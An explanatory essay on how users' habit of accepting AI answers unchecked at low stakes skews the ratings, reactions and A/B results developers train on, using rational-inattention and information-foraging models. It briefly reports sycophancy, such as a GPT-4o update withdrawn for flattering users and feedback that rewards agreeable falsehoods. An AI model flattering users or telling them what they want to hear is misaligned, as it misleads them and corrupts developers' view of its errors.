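# How users' tolerance for AI errors at low stakes distorts the feedback developers receive

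## What feedback do AI developers collect, and how could stakes distort it?

People use AI chatbots to answer questions, draft text and write code. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, according to the company's *From asking to doing* (2026). Developers learn about chatbots' errors partly from users' ratings and complaints, and from records of what users did after getting an answer. Users can report only the errors they find, and finding them usually takes verification, which means any effort to check whether an output is correct, such as opening a source, running the code or redoing the sum. People have more reason to verify when the stakes are high, that is, when they would lose something by accepting a wrong answer. If they verify only then, wrong answers in casual use will look satisfactory to developers.

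Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day, and both get the answer six grams. The usual limit is four. One of them is arguing over a quiz question in a pub and has already said six. He reads the answer aloud, wins the argument, and either taps the thumbs-up or puts the phone away. The other has a fever and has taken several tablets since the morning. She checks the leaflet in the packet, sees the lower figure and follows it. She may then tap the thumbs-down or write back that the answer is wrong, but quite possibly she just closes the app without leaving feedback.

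Suppose an AI gives the same wrong answer to two users, one chatting in a pub and the other dealing with a fever. The first may give it a thumbs-up or no rating, and the second a thumbs-down or no rating. The developer receives both copies of the answer with any ratings, but no record of either user's situation.

### What developers collect

Explicit feedback consists of judgements that users give on purpose, such as thumbs up or down, emoji reactions and written complaints. Users rarely give it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on its assistant's messages. About 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left them as a friendly way to end a chat.

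Implicit feedback is user behaviour that developers interpret as a judgement. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the following day. Accepting code or copying a paragraph can also be implicit feedback.

The user's next message is the richest of these traces. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations. They sorted negative feedback into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer was wrong, says so and supplies a correction, or asks for something missing. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Only two of the four kinds state that anything was incorrect. One of the paper's examples, a request to label the y-axis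 of a plot, concerns an incomplete answer rather than a false one. Developers also have to find this feedback automatically. A small language model that Liu and colleagues tested on this task found about 36% of the feedback turns, and roughly four in ten of the turns it flagged contained no feedback.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers used a similar tool, a classifier that looks for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and labels each exchange good, bad or unknown. By July 2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. If a user replied happily that ChatGPT's answer had won them an argument at the pub, the classifier would very likely label the exchange good, even if the answer was wrong.

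Preference data show which of two or more outputs a person chose. Developers gather them from paid raters, side-by-side comparisons inside their own products, and public "arenas" where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote. *compar:IA* (2026) describes one such site, run by the French government.

An A/B test compares whole versions of a model. The developer gives a new version to a small random group of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the totals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the data the company compares. So the test aggregates the kinds of evidence about errors already described, without adding a new kind.

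### How a tap becomes training

OpenAI describes the usual sequence for training a model that has learned to predict text. The model first trains on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The qualities OpenAI tries to reward include correctness and whether users like the answer.

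No crowd of users could rate every trial response, so developers train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs as people would have judged them. With preference data the standard method gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If answer A leads by one point, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so being true raises an answer's score only to the extent that it influenced people's choices. People who did not check the answers chose by plausibility, meaning how correct each answer looked to them.

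Training on single reactions takes a slightly different method, which Han and colleagues describe in full. They assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request and the response. They labeled a response 1 if it received a Love reaction and 0 otherwise. Because Love reactions are so rare, the team over-sampled them until they made up a tenth of the data. A model trained on these labels then estimated the chance that a new response would receive a Love reaction. Next, a larger model wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, and the team used the highest-scoring one for the update. The scoring combined the predicted chance of a Love reaction with a helpfulness score built from expert annotators' preferences and a safety score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the Love prediction had a weight of 0.1 in one trial and 0.3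 in another.

In this scheme, an unnoticed error gets a label of 0, as do nearly all correct answers. The user's silence therefore makes a wrong answer look the same as a right one rather than rewarding it, and any other difference between them, such as a warmer tone, determines which scores higher.

Developers can also use the same scores to decide which versions to release. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's scores predicted the change in Love reactions during live A/B tests with a correlation of 0.95. This high correlation shows only that the scores predict Love reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using the score as a gate on releases, alongside separate checks that include factuality. OpenAI gave favourable A/B results more weight than the doubts of some expert testers when it launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for flattering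 users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post prompted by that episode, argues that choosing updates this way selects for models that keep people coming back, whether or not anyone intends it.

### From stakes to training in four links

For stakes to distort what a model learns, four things have to hold. Stakes must affect how much people check, checking must affect whether they notice errors, noticing must affect what they report, and reports must affect training. The first three combine by multiplication:

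reported errors = errors × share checked × share of those recognised × share of those reported.

The two middle factors together make up the catch rate, the share of errors that users both check for and recognise. A hypothetical example shows how much a difference in checking alone can distort complaint counts. Suppose a model makes a thousand errors at high stakes and a thousand at low stakes. Users check 60% of the high-stakes errors and 5% of the low-stakes ones. In both groups, they recognise 80% of the errors they check and report 10% of those they recognise. The developer then receives 48 high-stakes reports and 4 low-stakes reports. If both groups asked the same number of questions, the model would appear from the complaints to err twelve times as often at high stakes, although the error rates are identical.

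Any of these links might fail, and then the stakes would make little difference to what the model learns. People may check about equally often whatever the stakes, out of habit or because checking is so easy that everyone does it or so hard that nobody does. They may also misjudge the stakes. The man in the pub thinks he has nothing to lose, but he may remember "six grams" the next time he has a fever.

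Checking can fail to expose an error, for example when the page a user consults repeats the mistake. Users also notice some errors without deliberately checking, such as when a program crashes or a picture shows a hand with six fingers. The satisfaction figures from Chatterji and colleagues are consistent with users noticing more of these errors in images and code. The ratio of good to bad exchanges was only 1.7 for images and other media and 2.7 for technical help, compared with more than seven for self-expression, a category of chat and personal reflection in which there is less to get wrong. But the ratios alone are equally consistent with the models of 2024 and 2025 being worse at images and code.

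People complain about things other than errors and stay silent about errors they have noticed. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give refusals positive feedback. If hardly anyone who notices a dangerous mistake reports it, feedback from high-stakes use is as uninformative as feedback from low-stakes use, and developers would be poorly informed for a reason other than the stakes.

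Developers learn about some errors without relying on user reports, which weakens the link between users' tolerance and training. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI reports that on anonymised prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic, the new model's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Such a sample includes the quiz question whether or not anybody complained about it. User reports are still part of evaluation, though. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it cited 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, also has a section on performance in cases flagged by users. The woman with the leaflet might have contributed a case to such a collection, but the man in the pub could not have.

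### Why an error draws no complaint

A wrong answer can pass without protest for four different reasons, and a log may show the same thing for all of them.

The user may not have noticed the error. Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* quotes a user wondering how often they skip the fact-check and accept wrong information as true. Users cannot answer this about themselves, because they did not check the information.

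A user who doesn't report an error may have noticed it and not minded. For example, someone who wants a comic birthday poem might see that it gives the wrong year for the moon landing and send it anyway. The lack of a complaint then accurately reflects the user's preferences, even though the year is wrong.

The user may also have noticed the error and minded it but told nobody, like the woman who followed the leaflet and went to bed. The developer never got the information it needed from her.

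Lastly, the user may prefer an agreeable falsehood, and can then easily go from not reporting an error to praising it. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. This cause is easy to confuse with failing to notice the error, because the two often occur together. The man in the pub did not know that six grams was wrong, and he was also pleased that the chatbot took his side. Showing him the leaflet afterwards would help to separate the two causes. If he withdraws his thumbs-up, he gave it because he missed the error. If he lets it stand because the answer won him the argument, he was rewarding agreement. Neither figure would have pleased the woman, so if she had missed an error, it would have been only a failure to notice.

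The remedy depends on why an error is missing from the feedback. Links to sources could help users who would object to the error if they saw it, because they make checking quicker. An easier complaint form could help users who have already seen the error. Neither does much when a user prefers the false answer.

### What people use chatbots for

How much this matters in practice depends on how much use is casual, and the closest evidence is data on what people ask. Chatterji and colleagues had language models classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up roughly 77% of the messages. By purpose, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the chatbot to produce something, and 11% only expressed a thought or feeling.

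OpenAI has since extended the series with files released in October 2026, based on a million classified messages a month from adult users. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews those files.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
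| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports from the same release that seeking information and writing now each account for about one message in five. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, leaving out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Rijo adds that OpenAI excludes people who have refused to let it train on their data. That exclusion is convenient for studying feedback, since the remaining users are those whose conversations the company may learn from.

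The table does not measure stakes, and use outside work is not always trivial. One label under practical guidance covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about a drug dose and one about a face cream can get the same label. The instructions for recognising a request for information or advice give as examples both a question about who was president after Lincoln and one about choosing a health plan. A second study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), draws on conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It argues more broadly that counting topics does not describe use, because the manner of a conversation matters as much as its topic.

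Developers also judge stakes by topic when they test for accuracy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts, which came from areas such as medicine, law and finance. The two identically worded paracetamol questions would both qualify, although one of the people asking stood to lose only an argument. The fall in work-related messages doesn't show that ChatGPT's users now have less at stake, because questions asked outside work can also have high stakes, as the feverish woman's did.

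## When is it rational to accept an AI answer unchecked?

Checking an answer pays off when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds the trouble it takes. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would expose the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the verification cost, meaning the time, effort or money that checking takes. A user who wants to come out ahead over many questions should check when

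p × d × L > c

and accept the answer otherwise.

Neither of the two people who asked about paracetamol knew that the answer was wrong. Suppose both put the chance of an error at 5%, thought a minute with a leaflet would expose an error nine times out of ten, and valued that minute at 20 pence. (All these figures are invented.) The man in the pub would lose perhaps 50 pence worth of pride if someone corrected him. A check saves him 0.05 × 0.9 × 50 pence on average, a little over 2 pence, so he does better to skip it. Checking would be worth his time only if the chance of an error were above about 44%. The woman with the fever might put the harm of an overdose at £20,000. Her check is worth £900 on average, and it would still be worth making if the chatbot got such questions wrong only once in 50,000 times.

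Many questions fall between these two, and whether to check the answer can depend on how reliable the available check is. Suppose someone copying a statistic from a chatbot into a work email would lose £10 worth of goodwill if it were wrong. With the same 5% chance of error and 20 pence cost of checking, a check that finds nine errors in ten is worth 45 pence, so she should make it. If most pages on the subject repeat the chatbot's mistake, so that a check finds only three errors in ten, it is worth 15 pence and she should not make it. People therefore have less reason to check for errors that are harder to detect.

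The formula includes only the user's own loss. If the man in the pub had read a leaflet and tapped the thumbs-down, the developer might have corrected the answer before the next person with a fever asked. His calculation leaves out that benefit to other people, so a choice that is rational for him can still deprive the developer of information worth far more than 20 pence.

### Attention at a price

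The checking rule treats verification as a single act that takes a fixed amount of effort, like opening the leaflet. But users often check more loosely, by rereading a sentence, wondering whether a figure sounds high, or looking up one claim and letting the others go. Rational inattention, the economic theory in which people choose how much to find out because attention takes effort, covers this wider range.

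The theory began with the economist Christopher Sims. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, supposed that people's actions can respond to what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, as if all their knowledge of the world had to arrive over a slow telephone line. The measure of capacity comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to analyse telecommunications. It rests on entropy, a number for how uncertain someone is. If the possible states of the world have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, entropy is

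H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + …).

For an answer that is either right or wrong, entropy is highest when the odds are even (0.69, using natural logarithms) and zero when the user is certain. It is 0.33 when the chance of an error is 10% and 0.06 when it is 1%.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies rational inattention to choices among a few separate options. The model subtracts λ from the decision maker's payoff for each unit of entropy that attention removes on average. Matějka and McKay justify this with the example of a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which reduces the payoff by the same amount, so the total reduction is proportional to the expected number of questions. Sims's original version gave people a fixed amount of attention, whereas this model lets them use more when the stakes are high, which is the behaviour at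 issue here.

The best strategy turns out to have a simple form. When the true state gives option i a payoff of vᵢ, the person chooses it with probability

P(i) = P⁰ᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ).

Economists call this a logit rule. P⁰ᵢ is how often the person picks option i overall, averaged across all states, and it depends on λ and on what they believed before looking. Choices are partly random even though the person is doing as well as possible, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) illustrates this with an employer who seldom makes a terrible hire or turns away an excellent applicant, but often errs over borderline applicants. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on choices as dividing λ by ten, so higher stakes produce more attention in this theory.

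If two options look alike beforehand, the P⁰ terms cancel, leaving the formula used in reward models to predict which of two answers a person will choose. The gap in scores equals the difference in payoff divided by λ. On this reading, if a difference in quality matters a tenth as much to the user, the gap in scores is a tenth as large. If one answer looks better before anyone has studied it, its P⁰ is higher, so its appearance also raises its score.

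### When the best amount of attention is none

Suppose a user can either accept an AI answer or redo the work. Accepting the answer causes no loss if it is right and a loss of L if it is wrong. Redoing the work always gives a correct result but causes a loss of k. L is larger than k, since otherwise redoing the work would never make sense. Before choosing, the user can study the answer, which adds a loss of λ per unit of entropy reduction.

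Suppose this user accepts everything without looking. Would it help to look a little, and to redo the few answers that seem suspicious? Redoing a right answer wastes k, and redoing a wrong one gains L − k. The optimality condition that Maćkowiak and colleagues give for an option nobody uses implies that blanket acceptance remains best as long as

(1 − p) e^(−k/λ) + p e^((L − k)/λ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by e^(k/λ) and collecting the terms in p gives

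p ≤ (e^(k/λ) − 1) / (e^(L/λ) − 1).

At or below this threshold, the user does not check the answer. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) derive limits for a more general choice between two options. With these payoffs, their lower limit reduces to the same expression.

If everything is measured in minutes and k and λ are both one, redoing the work takes a minute and so does removing a unit of entropy. When L, the time lost by accepting a wrong answer, is two minutes, the user accepts the answer unchecked until the chance of an error passes about 27%. The threshold falls to 9% when L is three minutes and to 1.2% when it is five. If the chance of an error exceeds an upper limit, (1 − e^(−k/λ)) / (1 − e^(−L/λ)), the user redoes the work without reading the answer closely. When L is three minutes, this limit is 67%, so the user studies the answer only when its chance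 of being wrong is between 9% and 67%.

It can be rational to accept an AI answer without checking it at all, even when a brief check is possible. Checking is useful only if it sometimes changes the decision to accept the answer. When errors are rare or do little harm, finding evidence strong enough to justify redoing the work takes more effort than it is worth.

The value of attention, λ, varies with the person and the time of day. For someone tired or hurried, λ might be five minutes per unit, which raises the threshold for a five-minute loss from 1.2% to 13%. As λ grows without limit, studying the answer stops being worthwhile and the threshold approaches k/L, which is 20% in this case. This limit is the checking rule with redoing the work as the check, so c = k and d = 1.

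### How vigilance falls as models improve

Solving the same formula for L gives the highest stakes at which a user will accept an answer without any scrutiny:

L = λ ln(1 + (e^(k/λ) − 1)/p).

As p falls, L rises, so rational users stop checking at higher stakes as models improve. How fast L rises depends on what kind of checking is possible. The table keeps k at one minute and compares a user who can only redo the work with one who can also study the answer at λ = 1.

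| Chance that an answer is wrong | Highest unchecked loss if redoing is the only check | Highest unchecked loss if the user can study the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1% | 100 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

When redoing the work is the only check (middle column), a tenfold fall in errors multiplies the limit by ten. When the user can also study the answer (right-hand column), the same fall raises the limit by only a little over two minutes. This difference affects how worrying the fall in vigilance is. In the first case, the user tolerates an average loss of up to one minute per question however good the model becomes. In the second, the average loss at the limit shrinks from about 17 seconds at a 10% error rate to less than half a second at 0.1%.

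Which column is more realistic depends on the check. Maćkowiak and colleagues borrow from Sims the example of a prospector who has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil underground, and who can't choose to drill only a tenth of it. Finding a paracetamol leaflet is more like drilling, since it takes about the same effort however suspicious the user is. Rereading a paragraph for contradictions is closer to the kind of attention that people can adjust in small amounts. This makes the theory's prediction for dangerous questions uncertain. At λ = 1, a user facing a loss equivalent to several days would give the answer some attention at any error rate a chatbot is likely to reach, but may rationally skip checking if the only option is a lengthy check.

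The share of errors that users catch can fall much faster than the error rate. The next table shows this for the user with three minutes at stake, using the logit rule and counting an error as caught when the user redoes the work.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Errors noticed | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 |

At an error rate of 20%, this user catches 64% of the errors and needlessly redoes 8% of the right answers. At 10%, the user catches 12% of the errors and accepts more wrong answers than before, although the model makes half as many. This happens because, between the two limits, the user studies answers just enough that 9% of the accepted ones are wrong, whatever the overall error rate. As the model improves, the user redoes fewer answers and accepts more, but 9% of those accepted are still wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues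 list this as a general feature of rational inattention: small changes in people's prior beliefs often don't change the beliefs they finally act on. The user still benefits from the better model by spending less time studying and redoing answers.

Complaint counts would exaggerate this progress. If the error rate fell from 15% to about 8%, roughly the proportional drop that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, the user in the table would go from noticing seven errors in every hundred answers to noticing none. Across millions of people with different stakes and values of λ, the number of noticed errors would fall gradually, and it would fall late if people were slow to realise that the model had improved, but complaints would still exaggerate the improvement.

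### When AI changes how much people look into a question

The user in these examples already has an answer from the AI. At work, people also decide whether to use one at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task by hand, which takes labour and may fail too. The paper's formula for the net benefit of checking is the checking rule with L adjusted for this. It multiplies the chance of an AI error by the chance of detecting it and by what the worker gains from a second attempt, then subtracts the verification cost.

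In the paper's default settings, a worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time and is free to run. If the effort of working by hand also lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5, a worker who is good at spotting errors (1 on the paper's verification reliability scale) does best to delegate everything and check with moderate effort, which raises the success rate to 80%. A worker who is poor at it (0.1) does best to delegate everything and check nothing. Compared with working by hand, this lowers the success rate from 75% to 65% but raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 because it saves labour. The employer has more at stake in the result, and the value of this worker's output to the employer falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

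The worker who is poor at spotting errors does best by hand until the AI's success rate reaches 57%. Just above that rate, the best choice switches to delegating everything unchecked, and the share of tasks done correctly drops at once from 75% to 57%. A better AI therefore leads to worse work, even though the worker chooses rationally throughout. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps occur whenever checking takes effort and the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated.

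AI input can also make people examine cases more closely. Boyacı and colleagues study a person with limited attention who receives information from a machine without effort. The information is accurate but sometimes incomplete. For example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat patients, one in five of whom has the disease. A correct decision is worth one unit, and λ, the weight on her mental effort, is also one. She studies a case only if the chance of disease is between 27% and 73%, so at 20% she treats nobody and is wrong about one patient in five. If a machine clears half the patients with certainty, the chance of disease among the rest is 40%, so she examines them. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, but about four patients in every hundred now receive treatment they do not need, up from none.

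*Human and Machine* models a setting in which machine input always raises overall accuracy, even when it increases one type of error. The input can also lead people to put in more effort when they are most stretched, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A chatbot that marked its doubtful answers could have a similar effect. The user with three minutes at stake ignores an error rate of 5%. If all the errors lay in a quarter of the answers and the chatbot marked that quarter, each marked answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the user would catch 64% of the errors. But the machine in the paper never gives false information. A chatbot that marked incorrect answers as safe would draw the user's attention away from the errors.

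Advice can do harm even when it is correct and the user knows how reliable it is. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider people who receive AI advice and then decide how much further research to do. They judge only the quality of the final decision, not the effort behind it, which outsiders seldom see. They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when only two states are possible, such as an answer being right or wrong, but that it can when there are three.

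In their example, a patient may have a mild illness (30%), a severe illness (10%) or a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Treatment is worth 1 in a mild case, 3 in a severe one and −3 where it is harmful. Without AI, a doctor with λ = 1 does best to run some tests. She treats about 44% of the mild cases and 86% of the severe ones, and hardly ever treats a patient it would harm. The average benefit is 0.36 per patient. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case. The doctor treats those patients. Testing the others is no longer worth the effort, so she leaves them all untreated, including the mild cases she would sometimes have found. The average benefit falls to 0.30, but the doctor is better off by her own reckoning because she avoids the effort of testing.

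Chen and colleagues call this pattern concentrated shutdown. Something like it could happen with the paracetamol leaflet. If the chatbot had correctly given the limit as four grams, the woman with the fever might have been satisfied and never opened the leaflet, so she would not have read that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Checking has uses besides exposing errors, but a trustworthy answer removes the reason to check. Making advice more informative doesn't reliably solve this either. Chen and colleagues show that wherever some advice can do harm, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that worsens decisions before it improves them.

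### Can users apply the rule?

It can be rational to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who sees signs that usually indicate melanoma and acts on them, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor judged the probabilities correctly from the information available. Hullman and colleagues add that some mistakes are worse than others, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well someone decides. By the same reasoning, the man in the pub acted rationally if 5% and 50 pence were sound estimates when he made them. Even when the checking rule works as intended, it produces some overreliance, meaning acceptance of an AI output that is wrong.

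The formula's weak point is that it relies on users' estimates. The p in the formula is the chance that this particular answer is wrong, which may be far from the chatbot's average, and users have to judge it mostly from how the answer reads. Experience helps less than one might expect, because someone who has accepted a hundred answers unchecked remembers that nothing seemed to go wrong, even when an answer was false. A low estimate of p therefore leads users to skip the checks that could correct it.

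A bad estimate matters more when the decision is close. The woman with the fever should check if the chance of an error is above one in 90,000, so she could be badly mistaken about the chatbot's accuracy and still choose correctly. A mistake about L would be more serious. If she did not know that too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and thought the worst outcome was a stomach ache she would pay £1 to avoid, the check would seem to be worth less than 5 pence and she would skip it. People often consult a chatbot because they know little about a subject, so they may not know what is at stake either.

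Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that rational inattention does not require accurate beliefs, but in their theory wrong beliefs harm both the decision and the person's choice of what to look into before making it. They expect the theory to work best for decisions that people repeat, such as a personnel manager's reading of hundreds of CVs, and less well for sudden, unfamiliar ones, such as a driver's reaction when the car in front spins out of control. Chatbot use fits neither case neatly, because people ask questions many times a week, but the subject keeps changing and nobody tells them afterwards whether they decided well.

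Applying the rule also takes effort. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks whether an AI should give people honest probabilities and let them weigh the consequences themselves, or have caution built in. In the accept-or-redo problem, a user who knows the exact chance of an error and cannot learn more should redo the work when that chance exceeds k/L. Gans finds that, under certain conditions, honest probabilities serve people at least as well as built-in caution, whatever they are deciding, as long as they can work out and apply such cut-offs. If that takes too much effort, built-in caution can be better.

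Another objection is to using entropy as a measure of effort. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so by this measure a subtle error and an absurd one take the same effort to detect if they are equally likely beforehand. But Maćkowiak and colleagues cite experiments in which people judge numbers of balls on a screen, and telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although the entropy measure assigns both tasks the same effort. Similarly, a paracetamol limit of six grams is harder to recognise as wrong than one of six hundred. The zero-attention threshold for plausible errors is therefore probably higher than the formula suggests, as if λ were larger for them. Even users who allocate their attention sensibly would catch absurd errors more often than plausible ones.

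The main rival to the rational account comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice. They set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, without working out whether further search would be worthwhile. A satisficing chatbot user accepts an answer that seems adequate, without considering p or λ.

Maćkowiak and colleagues defend rational inattention as an "as-if" model, in which people need not solve any equations and may learn nearly the best habits through experience. This is most believable where people soon discover their mistakes, as when code crashes, and least believable for a false date that nobody looks up.

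Rational inattention and satisficing both predict that people will accept an AI's answer in casual use, so usage logs could not show which account is right. The predictions differ when the stakes rise. A rationally inattentive user checks more carefully and focuses on the mistakes that would do the most harm. A satisficer changes behaviour only if their standard for "good enough" also changes, which experiments could test by varying what people stand to lose. If users require only that an answer be clear and sound confident, they may accept a wrong dose as easily as a wrong quiz answer, and their feedback on medical questions would be no better at exposing errors than their feedback on quiz questions.

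## Why do people seldom open the sources behind an AI answer?

Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, with links to some of the pages behind it. In March 2025, people clicked on one of those links in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The checking rule would explain this if most of them had little to lose or good reason to trust the summary. But the rule takes the burden of checking as given, and that burden depends partly on what else the user could be doing. Information foraging theory covers this part of the decision. It holds that people seek information as animals seek food, trying to gain the most value per unit of time.

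### Patches of information

The theory comes from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, adapted biologists' models of feeding animals to people searching through documents, and they developed the theory further in *Information foraging* (1999). Berries grow in patches, and information also comes in clusters, such as a library, a website or a single page. A forager spends some time getting from one patch to the next (T_between) and some time exploiting each patch (T_within). If G is the total value gained, the average rate of gain is

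R = G / (T_between + T_within).

Most patches yield less the longer the forager stays, because the easiest berries go first and the later paragraphs of an article repeat the earlier ones. In the 1970s, the biologist Eric Charnov worked out that an animal should leave a patch when its current rate of gain drops below the average rate for the whole environment.

The less time it takes to find another web page, the sooner a reader should leave the current one. Suppose every page on some subject yields 6 units of value in the first minute of reading, 4 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and finding another page takes a minute. A reader who leaves after one minute gains 6 units every two minutes, or 3 a minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 10 units every three minutes, or about 3.3 a minute. That is the best rate, since a third minute would add only 2 units. If finding another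 page took four minutes, the reader should stay for three minutes, and if it took ten seconds, the reader should leave after one minute.

Pirolli and Card applied this to Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted large collections of documents into clusters. Their model implied that listing the most relevant titles first would raise users' rate of gain and shorten the time worth spending in each cluster. AI answers strengthen both effects considerably. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words, so a reader gets most of its value within seconds, and a chatbot user can get the next answer by typing another question.

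People need not calculate any of this. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), a review for Canadian military intelligence, describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people divided their time between tasks. Participants responded to their rate of success, but their behaviour best fit a rule of thumb in which they allowed a task a certain amount of time and added a fixed amount with each success. Pirolli and Card also accept that people satisfice, or settle for what is good enough, and suggest that this often amounts to optimising locally with limited information. If chatbot users follow a similar rule, an answer that merely looks right counts as a success and keeps them asking questions.

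### How much a correction must be worth

A user who has finished reading an answer can open a source, ask something else or stop. In foraging theory, the choice depends on what Pirolli and Card call the principle of lost opportunity, by which a forager ignores anything that yields less per minute than they could expect from continuing to search.

Bryant illustrates this with an example from Pirolli about a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10. One junk message in a hundred contains an offer that saves her $10, and every email takes a minute to read, so reading junk is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. When orders arrive once every four hours, looking only for orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk as well. When they arrive every hour, she earns about 16 cents a minute from orders alone and should ignore the junk. The amount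 of junk doesn't affect this decision.

The source behind an AI answer can be in the same position as the junk mail. Suppose another question to the chatbot yields one unit of value in 30 seconds, while opening a source and finding the relevant passage takes 90 seconds and has a 10% chance of correcting an error. In those 90 seconds the user could have asked three more questions and gained 3 units. If a correction is worth V, opening the source is worthwhile only when

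0.1 × V > 3,

so the correction must be worth more than 30 units, or as much as thirty ordinary answers. For the man settling a quiz question in the pub, it is probably worth less than one. For the woman deciding how much more paracetamol to take, it could be worth thousands.

This is the checking rule with 10% as p × d and the time taken multiplied by R as the verification cost c. It shows how a change in the AI product moves the break-even point even if the stakes stay the same.

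| Version of the example | A correction must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| As above | 30 units |
| The link opens at the right passage, so checking takes 15 seconds | 5 units |
| Another question takes only 10 seconds | 90 units |
| The chance of correcting an error falls to 2% | 150 units |
| Another question takes 10 seconds and the chance is 2% | 450 units |

A faster chatbot makes checking less attractive, even if its answers are no more accurate. If a developer speeds up the answers but not access to the sources, users will probably open fewer sources.

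The example assumes that the user always has another question worth asking. The man in the pub has only one. Once he has an answer, reading a source would take time from the conversation, and the value of that time is harder to put in units. The example also counts every further answer as a full unit, although some will be wrong too. If the errors matter, they make asking more questions less valuable and checking more valuable.

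### Clicks in ordinary searches

Pew's figures come from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches during the month, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%). Most summaries cited at least three sources, so a shortage of links doesn't explain the lack of clicks.

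Foraging theory would predict this pattern if the summary gives people most of what they came for. But Pew did not assign summaries at random, and part of the difference probably comes from the searches themselves. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches of ten or more words, but only 8% of those with one or two. They also appeared for 60% of searches beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who asks when a king died may want only the date, whether or not a summary appears. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so it may have misclassified some.

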